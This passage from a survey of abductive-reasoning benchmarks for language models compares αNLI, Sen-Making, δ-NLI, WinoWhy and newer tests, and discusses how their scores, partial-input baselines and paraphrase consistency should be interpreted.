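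(The paper's figures for the workers' ROCStories explanations, including ties, add up to 110.8%, so at least one is wrong.)

One example shows why the combination did well. A band starts to perform, the electricity fails and nobody can see, but the outcome to be explained is that people danced in a well-lit room. The worker wrote only that the people found the light switch, which wouldn't work with the power off. GPT-4 wrote that an audience member had a powerful flashlight and the band played acoustically, which is detailed but not very likely. Starting from the worker's idea, GPT-4 wrote that the band's manager found the circuit breaker and restored the power.

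The combined explanations are also two to three times as long as GPT-4's own, so raters may have preferred them for their length. The workers had also received more detailed instructions than GPT-4. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the workers' instructions, the combined explanations kept their lead on SocialIQA (44% to 21%) but were nearly tied with GPT-4's on ROCStories (35% to 34%). The evidence that a human idea improves the explanation is therefore good for the SocialIQA half of the dataset but weak for the ROCStories half.

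Preferring detail also conflicts with choosing the most probable hypothesis, as in the story of Uncle Jock's money. "The power came back" is at least as probable as any longer explanation that includes it. The raters often chose the longer explanation, which suggests that they valued what Lipton calls loveliness as well as likeliness.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 50 UNcommonsense outcomes in November 2026. Another language model marked each explanation by checking whether it matched a reference answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest, at 78.7%, and Qwen-3.5-2B scored 34.7% when answering directly. The average over all eight was 60.7%, compared with 38.2% for writing explanations on αNLI's stories, even though those have more ordinary endings.

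This doesn't mean that unlikely outcomes are easier to explain. An ordinary ending may have many good explanations, and a model gets no credit for one that differs from the reference, as with Stephen's broken vase. The models did far better on αNLI's stories when choosing between two hypotheses, averaging 84.5%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash highest at 94.0%. Much of the gap between choosing and writing may come from marking written explanations against the reference.

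### Scoring the explanation as well as the answer

Dalal and colleagues tried to choose between two answers by scoring a model's explanation for each. Their questions come from COPA and e-CARE, two datasets that describe an event and ask for its more plausible cause or effect. (Only the questions about causes resemble abduction, since an effect is a prediction.) GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models wrote the explanations as chains of "if–then" steps, with the assumption behind each step. The researchers then measured four properties:

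- **Logical consistency** is whether a solver could prove the conclusion from the premise and the explanation, after GPT-3.5 had translated them into a logic program.
- **Parsimony**, or simplicity, has two measures. Proof depth is the number of rules in the proof, and concept drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that are in neither the premise nor the conclusion.
- **Coherence** is the average strength of the link between the "if" and "then" parts of each step, as estimated by a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.
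- **Linguistic uncertainty** is the amount of hedging, such as "might" or "probably". Another trained model scored each assumption and the summary of the explanation, and the researchers added the scores up.

A linear regression combined these measures into one score. The researchers fitted it on a small set of examples to predict whether an explanation supported the labelled answer. For each new question, the method chose the answer whose explanation scored higher.

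Suppose the question is why the lawn is wet, and the regression has learned this formula:

score = 0.60 + 0.05 × consistency − 0.03 × depth − 0.02 × drift + 0.30 × coherence − 0.10 × uncertainty

| Explanation | Consistency | Depth | Drift | Coherence | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Elephant | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.46 |

The weights and measurements are invented. Both explanations are logically consistent, so consistency cannot separate them. The rain explanation scores higher because it is shorter, introduces fewer new things, has stronger steps and hedges less.

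The full method chose the labelled answer 70% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-3.5 scored 43% to 63% when asked to judge which explanation was better, and guessing would score 50%. Human judges, all of whom co-wrote the paper, scored 90% to 100%. The next table averages the results over the three models and two datasets.

| Criterion | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with all the criteria above it |
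|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Proof depth | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| Concept drift | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Coherence | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Linguistic uncertainty | 61.8% | 73.0% |

Hedging was the best single criterion but added only 2.5 points to the other four, so it mostly duplicated their information. The two measures of parsimony together added about 14 points to consistency. Explanations for wrong answers had 6% more proof steps and 10% more new nouns on average, because the models brought in extra premises to defend those answers.

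### Quality, or a sign of the right answer?

The regression was trained to predict labels, so it gives higher scores to anything that tends to accompany a right answer, whether or not it makes an explanation better. The clearest example is hedging. "It rained" and "perhaps it rained" offer the same explanation of the wet grass, yet deleting every "might" could raise the elephant's score. If a model hedges more when it defends an answer it rates as unlikely, then choosing the less hedged explanation just selects the answer the model already rated as more likely.

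Parsimony is a more plausible measure of quality, since many philosophers count simplicity as an explanatory virtue. But counting nouns is a crude way to measure it. A chemical account of why opium puts people to sleep has to mention molecules and nerve cells, so it has more concept drift than the empty explanation "dormitive power" and counts as worse by this criterion. None of the criteria measures factual accuracy, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a false explanation can be logically consistent.

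The method's choices had a correlation of 0.64 with human judgments, while the correlation for GPT-3.5 as a judge was 0.31 and not statistically significant. However, the two explanations in each comparison always support different answers. The human judges nearly always chose the explanation for the labelled answer, so a method that detects right answers will agree with them even if it can't recognize a good explanation. A better test would compare a good and a bad explanation of the *same* answer.

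### Simplicity with a known answer

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, measured simplicity without using plausibility labels. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two otherwise equal theories. Each question describes a hierarchy of invented kinds. For example, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all "dalpists" and are all "rainy". The simplest hypothesis that explains the three observations is that dalpists are rainy. Because the kinds are invented, a model can't answer from knowledge of the world.

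The researchers build the full tree first and then hide some of its facts, so they know the simplest set of hypotheses in advance. Weak accuracy counts any answer that explains all the observations, while strong accuracy counts only the simplest one. A third measure gives partial credit:

quality = (average number of uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average number of uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer)

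A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the proofs of the observations, and an answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. In an example with real animals, the simplest answer has three hypotheses, each used three times. A clumsier answer has separate claims about rats and squirrels instead of "all rodents are mammals", and includes "all cats are hairy" although it already includes "all mammals are hairy". Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, an average of 2 compared with 3 for the simplest answer, so its quality is 2/3.

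All the models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy on small trees with one hidden fact. With several hidden facts, most fell below 50% once the tree had a second level. GPT-5.4 and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, did better, but they too found a working explanation more often than the simplest one. Common mistakes were repeating an observation as its own explanation, adding hypotheses that the tree made unnecessary, and reversing a relation, as in "all mammals are cats".

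This is close to a direct test of whether a model prefers a better explanation to an adequate one. Three people with science or engineering degrees chose among candidate answers to 100 of the questions, and the quality measure agreed with the majority choice 79% of the time. A rule based on length agreed with it only 51% of the time.

The measure doesn't transfer easily to everyday cases, though. Sun and Saparov's own example of Occam's razor is birdsong outside the window, which could come from a bird or from someone playing a recording. Each explanation uses one hypothesis to explain one observation, so both would get the same score if uses were counted. People prefer the bird mainly because birds are more common than people playing recordings of them.

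### When neither answer explains

Models tested on αNLI could not reject both hypotheses, although the people who set its human score could. Van Fraassen's worry about choosing the best of a bad lot therefore applies to the models' scores. In March 2026, Abe and colleagues published a test in which "Neither is a good explanation" is the right answer half the time.

The design with a "neither" answer used Peirce's early idea that abduction is a syllogism with one premise and the conclusion swapped. If everything in a bag is white and these balls came from the bag, then these balls are white. Abduction starts from the rule that everything in the bag is white and the observation that these balls are white, and infers that they came from the bag. A hypothesis counts as right if the observation follows from it and the rule. The model can choose the hypothesis, its negation or "neither".

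The researchers combined 27 sets of terms with eight patterns to get 216 items. With the balls and the bag, the patterns are:

| Rule | Observation about the balls | Right answer | What the rule and observation prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the bag is white | White | In the bag | Nothing |
| Everything white was in the bag | Not white | Not in the bag | Nothing |
| Nothing in the bag is white | Not white | In the bag | Nothing |
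| Nothing white was in the bag | Not white | In the bag | Nothing |
| Everything white was in the bag | White | Neither | In the bag |
| Everything in the bag is white | Not white | Neither | Not in the bag |
| Nothing in the bag is white | White | Neither | Not in the bag |
| Nothing white was in the bag | White | Neither | Not in the bag |

Abe and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt:

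| Model | All items, no examples | "Neither" items, no examples | All items, eight examples | "Neither" items, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 0.9% | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 28.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 12.0% | 28.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 0.9% | 75.5% | 63.0% |

Without examples, GPT-4 scored slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing, but a model that always answered "neither" would have scored 50%. GPT-4 never answered "neither" on the 108 items where that was correct, but it got 90 of the other 108 right. On ordinary deduction with the same terms, it scored 72.2% without examples and 95.8% with them.

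The mistakes suggest that GPT-4 could detect a logical connection but not its direction. In every "neither" item, the rule and the observation together prove one of the other two options, and GPT-4 chose that option on 103 of the 108 items. For example, if everything white was in the bag and the balls are white, the balls must have been in the bag. The rule and the balls' colour are an excellent reason to believe that the balls were in the bag, but having been there doesn't explain why they are white. GPT-4 confused the two kinds of "why" that Hempel distinguishes, why we should believe something and why it is so.

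The score of zero also understates how reasonable the mistake is. The option GPT-4 chose is certain to be true, so it would be the correct answer under αNLI's rule of choosing the most probable hypothesis.

Abe and colleagues also looked for belief bias, the tendency to reason worse when the content conflicts with common sense. They sorted the items by whether the rule was believable (people who had a fun time are smiling), unbelievable (everything from the sweet restaurant is spicy) or neutral. GPT-4 scored 47.0% with believable rules and 34.8% with unbelievable ones. The gap is larger when the "neither" items are excluded, since they make up half of each kind and GPT-4 missed all of them. On the remaining items, it got 31 of 33 right with believable rules and 23 of 33 with unbelievable ones. All four models did better with believable rules than with unbelievable ones, whether or not they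 were given examples.

The results may not apply to current models. The models tested are old, and they could write no more than ten tokens (about seven words), so they had no room to reason before answering. The test also doesn't require models to compare rival explanations, because at most one option in each item explains the observation. Abe and colleagues point this out and leave choosing among several real explanations to future work. The "neither" option tests whether a model can reject a bad lot, but only one whose candidates fail to explain the observation, rather than one whose explanations are unlikely.

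### Several causes at once

*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets any number of candidates be right. Each question gives a real event from the news and about 20 documents, and asks which of four options are direct causes of the event. Sometimes one option is that none of the others is a correct cause. In one item, the event is that videos of an assassination spread on social media. The right answer is that a man fired twice at Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister of Japan. The wrong options are that the gun was handmade, that security arrested the suspect, and that Abe took a government post in the early 2000s.

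The dataset has 2,831 questions, and about 44% of those in the training and development sets have more than one right answer. Its distractors are events that happened after the outcome, events that only share names or keywords with it, and background conditions. A system can reject the later events by checking dates, but background conditions are harder to reject because they are often part of the explanation. In the paper's example of a flood, heavy rain counts as a direct cause but global warming does not. Three annotators judged how strongly each pair of events was connected, and their agreement was only moderate (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

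An answer scores 1 if it is exactly right, 0.5 if it includes only some of the right options, and 0 if it includes any wrong one. This scoring favors leaving out doubtful options. Suppose a system is sure of option A, has ruled out C and D, and thinks that B is right with probability p. Answering A alone scores 1 − 0.5p on average, and answering A and B scores p. Adding B raises the expected score only if p is above two thirds.

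The best of the 19 systems on the final leaderboard scored 0.95. It searched the documents, had a language model reason about the options and then corrected answers that were inconsistent with each other. The second-best system scored 0.91, and its language model judged each option separately. The options can be judged separately because the right answers are joint causes rather than competing explanations, as Salimi and colleagues note in classifying the task. For example, heavy rain and a broken dam can both cause the same flood.

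Allowing several answers can still show whether a model would accept more than one hypothesis, which a forced choice hides. Salimi and colleagues gave eight models selection tasks, including αNLI, in two formats, one that required exactly one answer and one that allowed more. Accuracy fell for every model in the second format, by 10.6 points on average and by 27.7 for the smallest model. On αNLI, where only one hypothesis counts as right, a model that ranks the two correctly can lose the point by accepting both. Accepting the second may be a mistake, or the story may have two good explanations, as Sadie's hike does.

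## The four datasets side by side

Someone waters a plant every day, and a month later it is dead. The watering is the likeliest culprit, because roots rot in soil that never dries out. Each of the four datasets could use this story, but only in αNLI would a model have to work out what killed the plant. (All the sentences in this table are invented.)

| Dataset | What the model reads | Options | Right answer |
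|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | Mara watered her new plant every day. A month later, it was dead. | The roots rotted in the wet soil. / The roots thrived in the wet soil. | The roots rotted. |
| Sen-Making | Mara waters her dead plant every day to make it grow. | A dead plant cannot grow. / Dead plants are often brown. / Plants need water to grow. | A dead plant cannot grow. |
| δ-NLI | Premise: Mara watered her plant every day, and a month later it was dead. Hypothesis: Too much water killed it. Update: The pot has no drainage holes. | Strengthener / weakener | Strengthener |
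| WinoWhy | The daily watering killed the plant because it was too delicate. "It" refers to the plant because too much water is bad for roots. | Plausible / implausible | Implausible |

The αNLI item is about why the plant died, but answering it takes little knowledge of plants. The distractor changes one word of the right answer, as a crowdworker might have done, and thriving roots don't kill a plant. If the distractor were "The room was too dark", a model would have to compare two plausible explanations. People could then dispute the label, and both explanations could be true, since soil dries more slowly in the dark.

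In Sen-Making, the plant's death is part of the statement, and the question is why watering the plant is pointless. The right answer doesn't depend on how the plant died. In δ-NLI, the model is given the hypothesis that water killed the plant and determines only whether the missing drainage holes make this more likely.

In WinoWhy, the text gives the cause of death and the item gives what the pronoun refers to. The model judges whether a sentence about roots explains why "it" means the plant. That sentence is true, but it also fits a twin text in which the watering was "too frequent" and "it" means the watering.

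The next table compares the four datasets on the points that matter for a test of abduction. The Sen-Making column covers only the task of choosing the reason a statement doesn't make sense.

| | αNLI | Sen-Making | δ-NLI | WinoWhy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The later observation | None observed; the model defends a verdict that a statement is absurd | Usually none; the hypothesis is still in doubt | None to infer from; the item states what the pronoun refers to |
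| Candidates | Events between the two observations | Reasons for the verdict | One piece of evidence at a time | One reason at a time |
| Source of distractors | Workers who edited right answers, then a filter using BERT | The worker who wrote the item | No distractors; workers wrote updates in both directions | Mostly the twin question and GPT-2 |
| Grade of wrong candidate | Mostly implausible; about 22% plausible but worse | Mostly true but irrelevant | Does not apply; updates must be consistent with the premise | Often true but irrelevant (twin), or poor (GPT-2) |
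| Label | The writer's intention | The writer's intention, checked by the researchers | The writer's intention, rated by three other workers | A vote of five workers |
| Options | 2 | 3 | 2 labels | 2 labels |

None of the original labels comes from a vote between rival explanations, although ChaosNLI later added such votes for αNLI's development set.

There is some evidence that the tasks draw on a common ability. Bhagavatula and colleagues trained BERT on αNLI's data before training it on other datasets. The extra training raised its accuracy on Winograd schemas, the source of WinoWhy's questions, from 70.0% to 74.0%, and on a similar set of pronoun questions from 72.5% to 86.0%. It didn't help on HellaSwag, which has far more training data of its own. The shared ability could be abduction, but it could equally be knowledge of everyday events.

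### How much accuracy survives without the full item

Partial-input baselines are hard to compare across datasets because both the full scores and the majority baselines differ. (The majority baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer.) One way to put them on a common scale is to calculate how much of a model's lead over the majority baseline survives when it sees less of the item:

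share retained = (partial-input accuracy − majority baseline) / (full-input accuracy − majority baseline)

| Dataset and model | What the model still sees | Calculation | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI, BERT | Both hypotheses | (59.5 − 50.8) / (68.6 − 50.8) = 8.7 / 17.8 | 49% |
| αNLI, BERT | Both hypotheses and O2 | (66.6 − 50.8) / (68.6 − 50.8) = 15.8 / 17.8 | 89% |
| δ-NLI (SNLI part), RoBERTa | The update | (65.1 − 50.3) / (81.6 − 50.3) = 14.8 / 31.3 | 47% |
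| δ-NLI (SNLI part), RoBERTa | The hypothesis and the update | (79.7 − 50.3) / (81.6 − 50.3) = 29.4 / 31.3 | 94% |

The same calculation for δ-NLI's ATOMIC part gives 53% with the update alone and 98% without the premise. For the social norms, which have no premise, the update alone retains 58%.

αNLI and δ-NLI look almost equally leaky, but the comparison is rough. Bhagavatula and colleagues used the large version of BERT, while Rudinger and colleagues used the base version of RoBERTa. αNLI was also filtered against BERT. On the version filtered against GPT, BERT retained only 26% of its lead with the hypotheses alone (5.8 / 21.9) and 82% without O1 (18.0 / 21.9). Filtering against GPT instead of BERT nearly halved the hypothesis-only figure, though the stories and the workers were the same.

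Similar shares can also have different causes. Part of αNLI's 49% may come from reasonably preferring the more common event. The 47% in δ-NLI is harder to justify, because whether an update strengthens or weakens a hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis is. The 94% in δ-NLI is less worrying, since a model can often judge an update soundly without the premise.

The share also depends on how good the model is. If a newer model scored 92.5% on αNLI and still got only 59.5% from the hypotheses alone, it would retain 21% of its lead (8.7 / 41.7), even though the data hadn't changed. We therefore can't use a partial-input score from 2019 to judge how much a 2026 model relies on the same clues.

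The papers that introduced Sen-Making and WinoWhy report no partial-input baseline, so the calculation is impossible for them. For the 2020 version of Sen-Making, Wang and colleagues warn of a leak between the tasks. Workers had to write all three reasons about the absurd statement, so a model that sees the reasons while choosing between the two statements can easily tell which one is absurd. Putting both tasks in one prompt will therefore inflate the score on the first.

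In WinoWhy, the source of a reason reveals a lot about its label. In an early round of voting, Zhang and colleagues found that workers accepted 992 of the 1,365 reasons that people had written for their own question. Suppose the final votes came out the same way, and imagine a solver that recognizes these 1,365 reasons, accepts them all and rejects everything else. If the other 373 all got negative labels, the solver would be right on

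(992 + 1,595 − 373) / 2,865 = 77%

of the dataset. If all 373 fell into the discarded middle group instead, it would be right on 90%. The best trained model of 2020 scored 77.77%.

### The same problem in other words

Unlike partial-input tests, which remove information from an item, another check changes the wording but keeps the problem the same. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) did this for 1,000 items, 250 from αNLI and 250 from each part of δ-NLI.

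Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk paraphrased both hypotheses in αNLI and the update in δ-NLI, leaving the context unchanged. A paraphrase had to keep the label, avoid contradicting the context and fit the same situation, but it could add small details. For a man at a grocery store checkout, "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". For two men carrying skateboards and adjusting their wheels, the researchers rejected a paraphrase in which the men re-wax their boards.

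Three workers each wrote three paraphrases of every item, while the page showed them how many words they were reusing. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase in context, which left 7,782 items, or seven to eight per original. Three other people checked a sample of 100, and agreement among all four was high (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

The researchers chose a sample that was half easy and half hard, according to an adversarial filter, and that covered the whole range of RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer. They drew on αNLI's public test set, but it contains only items that survived filtering, so they got the discarded easy ones from its creators. RoBERTa scored 53.6% on the original αNLI items in this sample, compared with 83.5% on the full test set. To correct for the sampling, the researchers reweighted the results to match the confidence levels in each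 ordinary test set.

Consistency here is the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. It is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all items, where θ is the model's accuracy over the wordings of one item. Two models with 80% accuracy can differ in consistency. If a model gets four of every five wordings right on every item, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and all its errors depend on the wording. If it gets every wording right on 80% of the items and every wording wrong on the rest, its consistency is 100%, and none of its errors depend on the wording. Srikanth and Rudinger later adapted this measure for δ-NLI items that share a critical atom.

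Most models fall between these extremes. Let A be overall accuracy and C consistency. Each answer is right or wrong, so the total variance in correctness is A(1 − A), and the part that comes from differences between wordings of the same item is (1 − C)/2. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of variance due to wording:

share due to wording = (1 − C) / (2A(1 − A))

For RoBERTa on αNLI, this is 0.137 / (2 × 0.815 × 0.185), or 45%. The same quantities show how often rewording would rescue a wrong answer. Given that the model got one wording wrong, the chance that it gets a randomly chosen wording of the same item right is

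(1 − C) / (2(1 − A))

For RoBERTa on αNLI, that is 0.137 / (2 × 0.185), or 37%. The table's last two columns show the results of applying the two formulas to the reweighted scores that Srikanth and colleagues report.

| Model and items | Accuracy on paraphrases | Consistency | Variance due to wording | Wrong answers that another wording would fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, αNLI | 81.5% | 86.3% | 45% | 37% |
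| RoBERTa, δ-NLI (SNLI) | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 32% |
| RoBERTa, δ-NLI (ATOMIC) | 77.9% | 87.1% | 37% | 29% |
| RoBERTa, δ-NLI (norms) | 87.8% | 91.9% | 38% | 33% |
| DeBERTa, αNLI | 77.3% | 79.7% | 58% | 45% |
| DeBERTa, δ-NLI (SNLI) | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% | 41% |
| DeBERTa, δ-NLI (ATOMIC) | 81.8% | 87.3% | 43% | 35% |
| DeBERTa, δ-NLI (norms) | 78.6% | 83.7% | 48% | 38% |

So wording accounted for roughly a third to a half of the variance in correctness, and the share was somewhat higher on αNLI than on δ-NLI. These figures are slightly too low because the consistency formula compares a wording with itself about one time in eight, which overstates every model's consistency.

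DeBERTa also lost accuracy when the wording changed. It got 85.6% of 250 original αNLI problems right, but 73.5% of their paraphrases. On the three parts of δ-NLI, it lost 4 to 7 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from the paraphrases themselves, since looser wording can make the right answer less obvious. The study didn't measure how consistent people are on the same items, so it can't rule this out.

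A model can be highly consistent without being accurate. GPT-3 Curie, a small version of GPT-3, was 88% to 91% consistent on δ-NLI but scored little better than chance. Two simple models trained from scratch were 100% consistent on αNLI with accuracies of about 52%, as one would expect from a model that always gives the same answer. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on more δ-NLI items made it less consistent, because it stopped giving nearly everything the same label. Pretraining on more text raised both accuracy and consistency.

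Annotation artifacts don't fully explain the inconsistency. Srikanth and colleagues trained a model on δ-NLI's updates alone and separated out the original items it labelled wrongly, which are unlikely to contain strong artifacts. On the SNLI part, full-input RoBERTa was 84.0% consistent on those items and 91.4% on the others. The gap was one point on ATOMIC, and on the social norms part consistency was higher on the items unlikely to contain strong artifacts. Even if a model retains only a low share of its performance on partial input, it therefore may not cope with new wording.

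RoBERTa was more consistent on paraphrases generated by language models than on those written by people, except for the social norms. The generated paraphrases stayed closer to the originals in wording and grammar, so a test that relies on them will tend to overstate how robust a model is.

### Generating hypotheses and selecting them

In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (April 2026) surveyed more than 60 papers on abduction in AI. Like Abe and colleagues, they separate generating hypotheses from selecting the best one, and they treat these as two successive stages that follow an observation.

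They place αNLI in the selection stage, as a choice among several hypotheses. They also place δ-NLI there, under tasks in which a model judges whether a single hypothesis is a plausible explanation. δ-NLI fits that description badly, because its labels show only whether the evidence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis.

Neither Sen-Making nor WinoWhy appears in the survey's table of classified papers, although the table includes Zhao and colleagues' work on LiPoR, which used both. Their formats would fit, since Sen-Making's choice among three reasons resembles αNLI, and WinoWhy's task of accepting or rejecting one reason resembles the survey's category for δ-NLI. But the survey defines abduction as starting from an observation to be explained, and items in these two datasets usually lack one.

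Salimi and colleagues also tested 11 models on both stages. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 tied for the best score at choosing between αNLI's hypotheses, with 87.2%, well below the 94.0% that Gemini 3.8 Flash later reached in *AbductionBench*. GPT-5.4's own explanations for αNLI's stories won 71.3% of comparisons with the human-written ones.

The gap between generating hypotheses and choosing among them is clearest on medical cases. GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when it was given a list to rank, but only 63.0% of the time when it had to come up with the diagnoses itself. A high score on any of the four multiple-choice tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model could have thought of the right hypothesis.

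The survey's main criticism is that existing benchmarks are static and shallow. They reduce abduction to one prediction from fixed evidence, while a doctor or an engineer orders another test and reconsiders. This is true of αNLI, Sen-Making and WinoWhy, but only partly true of δ-NLI, where each item adds a new fact. Even there, the model gets only one update and cannot choose it. The SNLI part has about nine updates per hypothesis, so someone could present several in a row, but people would have to label the combinations first.

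A related complaint is that a single right answer reveals little about how a model ranks the alternatives. αNLI's training set has about 13 hypotheses per story, and WinoWhy has about 10 labelled reasons per question. Both therefore allow a test of ranking, though their headline scores don't make full use of this data.

Salimi and colleagues also object that benchmarks concentrate on everyday stories, although researchers justify the study of abduction by pointing to medicine, law and science. The objection applies to all four datasets. Their items are also very short, and the survey's results suggest that the length of the text and the number of possible hypotheses affect difficulty at least as much as the subject does. On True Detective, a set of long mysteries with scattered clues, GPT-5.4 scored 42.9% and the average person 47%.

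Their last objection is that accuracy measures only the final answer, not the reasoning. This applies to choosing a reason as much as to choosing a hypothesis, so it also covers Sen-Making and WinoWhy, although both seem to address it by testing models on reasons. The model only has to recognize a reason that somebody else wrote, and it could pick "A dead plant cannot grow" by matching words.

### What a score supports and what to report with it

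A high αNLI score is evidence that a model can tell a likely step in an everyday story from an unlikely one. Showing that the model compares explanations would require its accuracy on items with coherent distractors, because a model could score about 88.9% by rejecting incoherent stories and guessing on the rest.

A good Sen-Making score supports the claim that a model can identify which fact counts against an absurd statement. A good δ-NLI score supports the claim that a model can identify whether evidence helps or hurts a hypothesis, but not that it can judge how probable the hypothesis then is. A WinoWhy score shows how well a model agrees with clear majorities about whether a sentence supports a given reading. It doesn't cover debatable reasons, because the dataset leaves out those that divided the voters.

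These datasets can remain useful after models have nearly solved them. Srikanth and Rudinger make this point about SNLI, which language models have largely saturated but which still serves for studying robustness and artifacts. For that purpose, accuracy needs some other figures beside it:

- **The exact items.** αNLI's training set never went through the filter that made its test set hard. δ-NLI's three parts need separate scores, and the 2019 and 2020 versions of Sen-Making are different tests.
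- **The majority baseline and a partial-input score from the same model.** For a model that answers prompts, this means showing it the options alone and requiring an answer. The baseline matters most for WinoWhy, where rejecting everything earns 55.67%.
- **Accuracy and consistency over several wordings.** The paraphrases by Srikanth and colleagues cover αNLI and δ-NLI. Sen-Making and WinoWhy would need new ones, preferably by people.
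- **Human agreement on the same items.** ChaosNLI supplies this for αNLI's development set. WinoWhy has no human score, so a user would have to collect one.
- **How the model learned the task.** A score after fine-tuning on thousands of items partly reflects the workers' habits. A score without fine-tuning may reflect memorized test items, since all four datasets have been public for years.
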